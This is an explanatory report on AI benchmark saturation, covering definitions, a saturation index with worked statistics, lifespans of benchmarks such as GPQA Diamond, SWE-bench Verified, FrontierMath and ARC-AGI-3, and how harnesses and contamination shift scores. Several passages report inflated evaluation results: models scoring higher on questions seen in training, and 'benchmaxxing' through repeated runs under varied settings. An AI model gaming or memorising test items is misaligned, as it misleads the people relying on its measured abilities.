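# Benchmark saturation and the reading of AI capability trends

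## What does it mean for a benchmark to be saturated?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies run different models on the same tasks and compare the scores. Benchmarks cover school mathematics, medical knowledge, programming, translation and much else, and developers usually publish benchmark results when they release a model.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high on it, and so close together, that the scores no longer show which model is better. A recent example is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The testing company Vals AI no longer runs it on new models, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page, where the top three scores on 1 September 2026 were 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. In *rip classic benchmarks*, the research group Epoch AI says GPQA lasted remarkably long but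 is now clearly saturated.

Researchers usually respond to saturation by writing a harder benchmark. The old and new scores are then on different scales, so anyone who wants to know how fast AI has improved over a decade has to relate scores from different benchmarks. How often this change of scale happens depends partly on what counts as saturation, and people use the word in different ways.

### From answers to scores

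*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, names the parts of a test. A task is a single problem with its own criterion for success, and each attempt at it is a trial. A grader scores each trial. It may compare a multiple-choice answer with an answer key, run a program's tests, or have another model judge the output against a written standard. The benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right.

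Model outputs vary, so a model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. At a 75% chance of success per trial, it passes three trials in a row only about 42% of the time. When a model works through many steps with tools, the score measures the model and its harness together, the harness being the software that supplies the tools and repeated steps. The score also depends on the grader. On a task about booking a flight, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but failed the task as written.

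Benchmark scores are evidence of progress because the tasks stay fixed. If this year's model solves problems that last year's could not, under the same conditions and without having seen the answers in training, the model has probably improved. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, add that benchmarks also steer progress, since a new record brings recognition. *State-of-the-Art*, a 2025 study of benchmarking culture, describes how small gains on a single standard metric create an impression of steady progress. Its example is GLUE, a language benchmark whose headline score is a plain average over nine quite different tasks. Weighting the tasks equally is somewhat arbitrary, but it produces a single number that people can plot over time and extrapolate.

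### Floor, ceiling and noise

A benchmark's useful range is narrower than 0% to 100%. The floor is the score expected from random guessing, which is 50% when there are two equally common answers, as Ott and colleagues note, and 25% on a four-option test such as GPQA Diamond. The ceiling is the highest score achievable in practice, which is below 100% when the answer key contains errors. Headroom is the difference between the best current score and the ceiling.

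A benchmark's ceiling is hard to determine. The benchmark catalogue website labindex cites an estimate that about 8% of GPQA Diamond's questions may be invalid. That would put the ceiling near 92%, or slightly higher with lucky guesses, but the best model has since scored above 95%. Either fewer questions are invalid than estimated, or models sometimes give the same wrong answers as the answer key.

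Between floor and ceiling, the score follows an S-shaped curve as models improve. A question separates models best when its difficulty is close to their capability, because much weaker models nearly all miss it and much stronger ones nearly all get it right. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper on the political economy of AI measurement, bases its formula for a benchmark's value on this point. A benchmark adds up many such questions, so early improvements bring few points, and the score climbs fast once models reach the difficulty of most of the questions. Near the top, only a few hard or faulty questions remain, and the same improvement may add a point or two.

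Scores also carry sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool that tests the same skill. A different draw would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the model's true level on the whole pool. For a score s on n right-or-wrong questions it is

√( s(1 − s) / n )

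and 1.96 standard errors on either side give the usual 95% confidence interval. On 198 questions the standard error is 3.6 percentage points for a model at 50% and 1.7 points for a model at 94%.

As scores approach 100%, the differences between models shrink faster than the noise. On the simplest S-shaped curve, a logistic from 0% to 100%, a small gain in capability changes the score s in proportion to s(1 − s), while the noise is proportional to the square root of that quantity. The ratio of signal to noise at 94% is therefore a little under half of what it is at 50%, and at 99% it is a fifth. A benchmark's ability to distinguish models fades gradually, so there is no particular score at which it stops being useful.

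### Human level, ceiling or separating power

One common definition of saturation is based on human performance. Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, describe saturation as the point where the best models match human performance within the margin of error. A well-known chart by Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, also uses human performance as the reference point. It sets each benchmark's first result at minus one and human performance at zero, so saturation appears as a rise to zero.

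A human baseline makes a score meaningful outside the field, but it is a poor guide to whether a benchmark still works. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) argue that human baselines are often missing or inconsistent, and that models can all pass the human mark and still differ measurably. On GPQA Diamond, for example, experts score 81.3%, according to labindex. The top five models in the leaderboard snapshot that Akhtar and colleagues used already scored between 82.9% and 87.7%, and the record has since risen by almost eight points. Passing the human mark also does not show that a model has mastered the skill. Kiela and colleagues pointed out that models with superhuman scores still failed on simple challenge examples.

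Ott and colleagues instead call a benchmark saturated only when the test itself allows no further gain. This excludes cases where the record stops rising because the technology has stalled or researchers have lost interest in the test. The definition is clear, but applying it requires knowing the highest achievable score, which is usually unknown, and a fixed threshold such as 95% can't replace it. A test with faulty answer keys for 10% of its questions may leave no room for improvement above 90%, whereas a test with 10,000 sound questions can still distinguish a model at 97% from one at 98%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, therefore looks for evidence of saturation in how closely scores cluster within a dated group of models, under a stated test procedure, and gives little weight to the top score alone.

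A benchmark can also be called saturated when differences in score no longer separate models of different capability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses the word in this sense. For its experiments, the paper counts an individual question as saturated when the three strongest reference models all answer it correctly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models, and checks each benchmark for saturation to make sure that its ranking is usable. Whether a benchmark is saturated in this sense depends on which models are compared, since a test on which the leading models tie may still rank much weaker models reliably.

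The tie among the leading models is the problem for measuring a trend in the best models, because that trend consists of the differences between one leading model and the next.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues, in a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and also approaching the ceiling that the results suggest. If the scores are indistinguishable but still well below that ceiling, the benchmark is stagnant. A breakthrough in model design can end stagnation by separating the models again. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as an example in the slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*.

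To measure saturation they take the scores of the five best models on a leaderboard, from s₁ down to s₅, and compare the gap between first and fifth with the noise. The standard error of one score is

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n^α )

With α = 1 this is the ordinary formula. Their default is α = 0.5, which replaces the number of questions by its square root, so that a test of 10,000 questions counts as 100. They call n^α the effective test size. The standard error of the gap combines the errors of the two scores:

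SE(gap) = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives the normalised gap R, and the saturation index follows from R:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE(gap)

index = exp(−R²)

If the five models tie exactly, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues sort index values into five bins: very low (under 0.01), low (0.01 to 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), high (0.7 to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above). Others have begun to reuse the scheme. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) keeps five models and α = 0.5 and adds seven writing benchmarks.

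### One leaderboard, two results

Suppose a test has 198 questions, as GPQA Diamond does, and the best model scores 94% while the fifth-best scores 91%, a gap of about six questions. The two values of s(1 − s) are 0.0564 and 0.0819, which add up to 0.1383. Dividing that sum by 198 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 2.6 points for the gap. R is then 1.14 and the index is 0.28, which is in the "low" bin.

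With the default α = 0.5, the divisor is the square root of 198, about 14. The standard error becomes 9.9 points, R drops to 0.30, and the index is 0.91, "very high". The leaderboard is the same in both calculations, but the smaller effective test size multiplies the standard error by 3.75. Because the index squares R, the exponent shrinks by a factor of 14.

The same pattern appears in five published cases that Akhtar and colleagues work through: MATH-500 (competition mathematics), LiveBench (a general test with regular updates), LiveCodeBench (programming), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions). The right-hand column below shows what their formula gives for the same figures at the full test size.

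| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, 1st to 5th (points) | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 198 | 3.0 | 0.91 (very high) | 0.28 (low) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | under 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | under 0.001 (very low) |
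| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | under 0.001 (very low) |

Every row changes its bin. The paper's own sensitivity table also shows most benchmarks changing bins. Between α = 0.5 and α = 1, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stay in the same bin. Between α = 0.5 and α = 0, where the number of questions has no influence, 23.3% stay. Using the top three models instead of the top five leaves 48.3% in the same bin. The order of the benchmarks is much more stable, with rank correlations of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.92 for the three comparisons. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that the ranking is stable and that most moves are between neighbouring bins. This reasonably supports statements like "this benchmark is more saturated than that one", but it does little to support the bin labels, and the worked example skips two bins.

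They shrink the test size for a practical reason. The benchmarks in their collection range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and at full size the largest would look unsaturated almost regardless of how the models performed. There is also a statistical reason to shrink it, because questions that come in groups carry less information than the same number of independent questions. Miller measured this effect on real model results. Accounting for the groups roughly triples the standard error for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and adds about 10% for RACE-H, another reading test. Setting α = 0.5 multiplies the standard error by about ten for a test as long as DROP and by about eight for one as long as RACE-H. The default therefore allows for far more noise than grouping explains, though leaderboards have other sources of error, such as differences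 in test set-up, that neither calculation measures.

The saturation index also omits a correction in the other direction, because it treats the two models' scores as independent. All the models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, so comparing two models question by question, as Miller does, cancels part of the luck. If the two models' results in the worked example had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap would fall from 2.6 points to 1.9.

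The 3-point gap between the best and fifth-best models in the example is too small to distinguish them. By the ordinary test, which Akhtar and colleagues also state, a gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, which is 5.2 points at the full test size and 3.7 even with the paired comparison. The "low" label is therefore misleading here, because of how the bins are set. Five models of equal ability, each with independent sampling error, would by luck alone show an average gap of about 1.6 standard errors between first and fifth. That gives an index near 0.07, so at full test size a perfect tie would typically count as low saturation. The bins make sense only with something like the default α. For LiveCodeBench, however, the default is misleading. It gives a "high" label, although the benchmark's gap of 3.9 points exceeds the 2.7 required at full size and the test therefore still separates the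 first model from the fifth.

The index also leaves out half of the definition, which is closeness to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score as a proxy for the ceiling, so the best model always counts as being at the ceiling, whether it scores 99% or 40%. For a given gap between models, the index is slightly higher in the middle of the scale, because sampling error is largest there. If the two models in the worked example scored 51.5% and 48.5% instead, with the same gap and the default α, the index would rise from 0.91 to 0.97.

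LiveBench has the highest index in the table, 0.99, with scores near 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation, but LiveBench still falls in their "very high saturation" bin and counts among the 29 of 60 benchmarks they report as highly or very highly saturated. To tell whether models have reached such a benchmark's ceiling or stalled below it, a reader has to look up the top score and judge separately where the ceiling is.

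## How quickly did successive generations of benchmarks saturate?

Scores on most well-known benchmarks for language models rose from the first published results to near the ceiling in one and a half to three and a half years, but some benchmarks took much more or much less time. The first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles took five years to reach that point, while the third version took six months under one test set-up and still has headroom under another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, concludes that models now saturate evaluations in months that were meant to stay hard for years. Some recent tests fit that description well, but the evidence is weaker for benchmarks in general.

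### Sixteen benchmarks from 1998 to 2026

In the table below, most early scores come from the benchmark's creators, and most high scores come from the models' developers. The high score is one near the ceiling or, for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the best so far. The table gives the number of months from the benchmark's release to that score.

| Benchmark | Released | Early score | High score | Months | Successor |
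|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1998 | over 99% | over 99%, 1998 | 0 | ImageNet |
| ImageNet contest | 2010 | 71.8% | 96.4%, 2015 | about 60 | no single one |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Jun 2016 | 51% | 93.2%, Oct 2018 | 28 | SQuAD 2.0 |
| GLUE | Apr 2018 | about 70 | 88.5, Jul 2019 | 15 | SuperGLUE |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 90.3, Jan 2021 | 20 | MMLU |
| MMLU | Sep 2020 | 43.9% | 90.0%, Dec 2023 | 39 | MMLU-Pro, HLE |
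| MATH | Mar 2021 | 6.9% | 94.8%, Sep 2024 | 42 | FrontierMath |
| HumanEval | Jul 2021 | 28.8% | 90.2%, May 2024 | 34 | SWE-bench |
| GSM8K | Oct 2021 | 55% | 92%, Mar 2023 | 17 | MATH |
| GPQA Diamond | Nov 2023 | about 39% | 93%, late 2025 | about 25 | HLE |
| SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024 | 33.2% | 97.0%, Sep 2026 | 25 | SWE-Bench Pro |
| FrontierMath | Nov 2024 | under 2% | 98% (Tier 4, v2), Sep 2026 | 22 | FrontierMath: Open Problems |
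| HLE | Jan 2025 | under 10% | 61.4%, Oct 2026 | over 21 | HLE-Diamond |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Nov 2019 | about 20% | 87.5%, Dec 2024 | 61 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Mar 2025 | under 5% | 84.6%, Feb 2026 | 11 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Mar 2026 | under 1% | 99.9% or 62.7%, Sep 2026 | 6, or not yet | none yet |

MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and the best systems in the 1998 paper already read more than 99% of them correctly. In ImageNet's yearly contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. The winning accuracy took five years to rise from 71.8% to 96.4%.

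The next three are language tests. SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and its score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer. GLUE and SuperGLUE each average scores across several language tasks. When SuperGLUE, the harder of the two, came out in May 2019, models were already approaching the human score for GLUE, 87.1, and they passed it that summer. They did not pass the human score for SuperGLUE, 89.8, until January 2021.

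MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, took longer to saturate. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and Google's Gemini Ultra reached 90.0% three years later. Researchers built MMLU-Pro in 2024, with more than 12,000 questions and ten answer options instead of four. According to Stanford HAI, models scored 16% to 33% lower on it than on MMLU, and the gap between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, widened from 1% to 9%. But by early 2026 the fifteen best models were close together again, scoring between 87% and 91.2% on MMLU-Pro.

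GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems), MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming exercises) all date from 2021. GPQA Diamond followed in late 2023. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% on it at the end of 2024, the best score of 2025 was 93%, and the record by September 2026 was 95.45%.

### SWE-bench Verified: 77%, 88% or nearly 100%?

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. When OpenAI released the set in August 2024, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks with the best available harness (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

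Published figures for the first months of 2026 seem to contradict each other because they use different scales. The summary page by Stanford HAI (2026) puts the rise at "60% to near 100% in a single year". Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained*, a software company's blog post, gives 87.6% for what was then Anthropic's newest general model, citing Anthropic's own documentation. Stanford HAI explains in the full chapter that it divides the year's best score by a human baseline, so a model that beats the baseline scores above 100%. The same chapter gives the plain percentage of solved tasks as 76.8% for the leading model in February 2026. If a score in the high seventies counts as close to 100%, the baseline must be around 80%. The summary page doesn't mention the scale, so a reader would naturally take "near 100%" to mean that models solved nearly every task.

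The 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 is the percentage of tasks it solved in Anthropic's own test set-up. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists the same model at 82.0%, because Vals AI runs the models it compares through one minimal harness that provides only a command line. On the same page, GPT-5.5 solves 82.6% of the tasks with the minimal harness and 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. The changelog of Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records that scores rose significantly when Epoch AI overhauled its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026.

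The record score seemed to be levelling off at that point. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI reported a gain of only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. The company blamed faulty tests and contamination, stopped reporting the score and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Scores then climbed again. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, a difference of four tasks out of 500 between first and third place. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. The ranking also depends on which tasks are counted, since DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all 45 tasks that would take a human developer more than an hour, while Claude Opus 5 missed about four of them.

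The successor, SWE-Bench Pro, lasted an even shorter time. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. After an audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

### Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) say they created *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) because MMLU was saturated, with models scoring above 90%. They intended HLE to be the last closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind, and subject experts around the world contributed questions in dozens of fields. The January 2025 version had 3,000 questions. Scale Labs, which runs one of HLE's leaderboards, reports that 2,500 remained after outside feedback and the removal of questions that a web search could answer.

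The best models initially scored below 10% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and had reached 38.3% by the end of 2025, according to Stanford HAI. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 61.4%, on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* page, which reports the company's own test runs. The next two results, 59.1% and 58.7%, came from two settings of a single model. HLE was therefore still not saturated 21 months after its release. But by late November, Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* page labelled the full exam "Legacy", and the company's main index used HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions divided equally between knowledge and reasoning. The date testers replace a benchmark is therefore a poor substitute for the date it saturates.

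Models progressed much faster on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, than on HLE. Its first three difficulty tiers date from 2024 and the hardest, Tier 4, from 2025. Stanford HAI reports a best Tier 4 score of 31.3% at the end of 2025. In *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, Epoch AI reports the next record, 38%. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems Epoch was scoring. But GPT-5.4 did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen (55%) than on the others (25%), so access does not seem to have inflated the result.

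In June 2026 Epoch revised Tier 4, correcting 12 of its roughly 50 problems and dropping seven others, according to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). On the revised version, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, according to an OpenAI figure reported in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. That score corresponds to missing one of the roughly 43 remaining problems.

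The rise from 38% to 98% within 2026 therefore reflects both better models and a better answer key. If all 19 problems had wrong or unusable answers, a model that solved everything correctly might have scored little more than 60% on the old version. This is an upper limit on the effect, since some corrections may have been minor. The gain from 75% to 98% took place entirely on the new version, so the change in the answer key did not affect it. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch's next step is a collection of questions that mathematicians have not yet solved.

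### ARC-AGI and the two scores of GPT-6 Astra

The ARC-AGI series began in 2019 with puzzles made of small coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Scores on the first version stayed low for years until OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% in December 2024, using a very large amount of computing power. The harder second version appeared in March 2025. Eleven months later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on it, according to Stanford HAI.

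The third version, which software developer and blogger Willison dates to March 2026, replaces the grids with simple turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Models are scored on how many actions they need compared with people. For the human baseline, the nonprofit behind the series tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. It found that people can solve all of the games, though not everyone does so efficiently. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

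Models initially scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and in July OpenAI explained why the score was still so low. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material (compaction), the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

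GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its results on a set of games that are not public, under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

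| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The headline scores, 99.9% with the adapter and 62.7% with the Standard harness, are the best under each and come from different effort levels. At maximum effort the scores were 98.6% and 62.7%, a gap of about 36 points. With the adapter, effort level hardly affected the score, and even the run with no extra reasoning beat the best Standard run by 34 points. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every effort level, costing roughly $17,000 to $23,000 each, against $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard runs. On the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved under both harnesses, it used about half as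 many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) with the adapter and finished 3.66 times as fast. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of game levels.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's from the Standard harness. Under the Standard harness alone, the record rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. This gain of 55 points, rather than 92, is still one of the steepest on any benchmark.

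Live Science reports that outside researchers objected that rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter and that the score rose from 98.6% in a draft of the announcement to 99.9% in the published version. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, saw signs of "benchmaxxing" in the change, meaning repeated runs under slightly different settings in search of the highest score. Both ARC-AGI-3 scores appear in ARC Prize's table, one for maximum and one for high effort, so the change amounts to quoting the best of six settings. It raised the reported score by 1.3 points, while the choice of harness changes the score by about thirty times as much.

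There are reasonable arguments for either harness. The adapter is the better guide to what Astra can do in practice, because the model also retains its earlier reasoning when customers use it in OpenAI's products, as a person playing these games would. The Standard harness treats all developers alike, and ARC Prize expects that a future general AI should manage with it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. A trend line has to use the same harness throughout, and most published scores for models before Astra come from the Standard harness. With that harness, ARC-AGI-3 still has 37 points of headroom.

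### Thousands of lesser-known benchmarks

Sixteen famous tests are a small sample. Ott and colleagues made the largest attempt at a broader picture, using 3,765 benchmarks for language and image tasks. They took results from 2008 to mid-2021 from Papers With Code, a website that collected scores from research papers. Their data therefore end before ChatGPT and come from a period when researchers usually built a separate model for each task.

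For each benchmark they drew the curve of record scores over time. Only 1,935 of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. For the analysis of shapes they required at least five records over at least a year, which left 654 benchmarks with 1,079 curves, since some benchmarks report several measures. A clustering algorithm then sorted the curves by shape:

- 460 curves (43%) rose more or less steadily.
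- 378 (35%) shot up early and then gained little.
- 241 (22%) stayed flat for a long time and then jumped.

ARC-AGI-1 later followed the last of these patterns. SWE-bench Verified followed a milder version, in which scores rose slowly for half a year before the final climb.

Benchmarks in the early-plateau group don't necessarily meet the researchers' own definition of saturation. The researchers judged closeness to the top by the best result anyone had reported, so a benchmark that everyone abandoned at 60% produces the same flat line as one that models solved completely. The data are also incomplete, as Ott and colleagues estimated from a sample of papers that the website held about a third of all record-setting results.

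They concluded that many benchmarks quickly approach stagnation or saturation, especially in the years just before the study. But they did not test the claim of acceleration, which would require measuring how long benchmarks from different release years took to reach a given level.

### Is saturation getting faster?

The time to saturation in the first table does not decline steadily. SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE, released from 2016 to 2019, took 15 to 28 months to saturate. The four tests from 2020 and 2021 took 17 to 42 months. GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, released between late 2023 and late 2024, took 22 to 25 months. By this count, the newer tests saturated faster than those of 2020 and 2021, and about as fast as the earlier language tests.

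How quickly a benchmark saturates depends heavily on the threshold. If saturation means a score of 90%, MNIST was saturated on the day it came out, but people misread only about 0.2% of its digits, and programs didn't get close to that error rate until 2012. Google's T5 model scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE five months after the benchmark's release, less than a point below the human score, but it took another 15 months for a model to pass the human score. Human baselines also vary by source. For GPQA Diamond, Artificial Analysis quotes 65% for experts with doctorates, while Stanford HAI uses 81.2%, so a model that scores 75% is above human level by the first figure and below it by the second.

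Benchmarks also start from different scores, which affects how long they take to saturate. GSM8K took 17 months and MATH took 42, but the first published result was 55% on GSM8K and 6.9% on MATH. A fairer comparison uses the odds of a correct answer, the number of right answers for each wrong one. On the S-shaped curve described earlier, steady improvement multiplies these odds by a constant factor over equal periods. The odds rose from 1.2 to 11.5 on GSM8K, a little over three doublings, and from 0.07 to 18 on MATH, almost eight doublings. One doubling took about 5.3 months on both benchmarks, so the whole difference in lifespan comes from the starting and final scores, not from the pace of progress.

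The same calculation for SWE-bench Verified, from 33.2% to 97.0%, gives six doublings in 25 months, or one every four months. That is somewhat faster than on the two mathematics tests, although SWE-bench Verified looks slower than GSM8K in calendar time. A doubling on MMLU took 11 months. These rates are only weak evidence of acceleration, because the benchmarks test different subjects and contamination may have raised the later scores on SWE-bench Verified. They do show that a list of benchmark lifespans can hide a speed-up as well as falsely suggest one.

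Famous tests are also an unrepresentative sample. People remember MNIST and ImageNet partly because they stayed in use for so long, whereas a test from 2025 or 2026 makes headlines when a model suddenly masters it. This difference alone would make saturation seem to accelerate. Less famous tests give a different impression. On TaxEval, a set of more than 1,500 tax questions, Stanford HAI reports that the fifteen best models of early 2026 scored between 74% and 77.1%, and one of them is a GPT-4o version from November 2024. New models had added less than three points in more than a year. On ClockBench, where models read the time from pictures of clock faces, the best model in March 2026 got 50.6% right, compared with about 90% for people. Neither result appears in the usual charts of saturated benchmarks.

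Leaving out benchmarks that have not yet saturated can also make recent lifespans look shorter than they are. A benchmark released in March 2026 can only have a known lifespan in December 2026 if that lifespan is nine months or less. An average of only the saturated benchmarks includes ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, at six months, but excludes HLE, which is still unsaturated after more than 21 months. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, so they include each one in the estimate as having survived at least that long. Treated this way, HLE counts as evidence against ever shorter lifespans, and so do newer tests such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of complex command-line tasks on which GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% according to Live Science.

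Comparisons within one family of tests give the best support for the claim, because the subject and often the authors stay the same, which avoids some of these difficulties. The three versions of ARC-AGI took 61, 11 and 6 months to saturate, although the last figure holds only with the adapter, and the first may be partly due to a lack of interest from the large AI companies. In programming, the record on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33.2% to 80.9% in 18 months. On SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and a lower starting point, it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Faulty tasks affect both figures, but only a large error would close the gap between them. In these two families, at least, new tests have been saturating faster since about 2024.

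## What makes a benchmark saturate?

The simplest cause of saturation is that models get better at the task. This explains most of the rise in leading models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Scores also rise when models have seen the questions in training or practised the test's format. Faulty answer keys and small numbers of questions can make models look equal when they are not. Several of these causes affected SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that OpenAI stopped using in February 2026.

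### Progress through a narrow range of difficulty

On the S-shaped curve described earlier, a rise in score from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 81, which is 6.3 doublings. On GSM8K and MATH, the odds doubled about every 5.3 months. At that pace, steady progress takes a benchmark from 10% to 90% in a little under three years, even if nothing is wrong with the test.

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined this rise question by question. They ranked six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, by performance on each benchmark, and had every model answer every question 20 times. For each question, they located the point in the ranking where answers changed from wrong to right. On average, this point came at a weaker model for GSM8K and MATH than for GPQA, where the change was also the most gradual. On PopQA, a set of factual questions,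 62% showed no upward trend from the weakest model to the strongest, so they did little to rank these six models by ability.

Frontier models follow a similar curve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits an S-curve to GPQA Diamond scores against the computing power used in training, and a more flexible curve gives much the same result. This smooth rise is consistent with real progress, but it doesn't rule out that larger models also memorise more.

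### Questions seen in training

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models had learned arithmetic or memorised GSM8K. Human annotators wrote 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, and the researchers kept them private. Harder problems could also lower scores, so the researchers compared the two sets. Annotators shown five problems picked out the one from GSM1k 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 problems from GSM1k and 4.1 from GSM8K.

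Accuracy on the new problems was up to 8% lower. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions tended to show larger drops (r² = 0.36), which suggests partial memorisation. Scores fell for Phi and Mistral models of almost every size, but the leading models of the time scored about the same on both tests. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned only its largest model's training data, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models learn arithmetic even if they have also seen the test. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems. Contamination therefore raised some GSM8K scores, but it does not explain why the best models reached the ceiling.

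More recent coding models show a larger gap on a similar comparison. DeepSWE is a set of 113 programming tasks that, according to Epoch AI, its creators wrote from scratch to limit contamination. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis adopted it in place of SWE-Bench Pro. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 of these tasks and adapts the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) ran two models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the changed tasks are harder. Comparing human solve rates on the two versions, as was done for GSM1k, could settle this.

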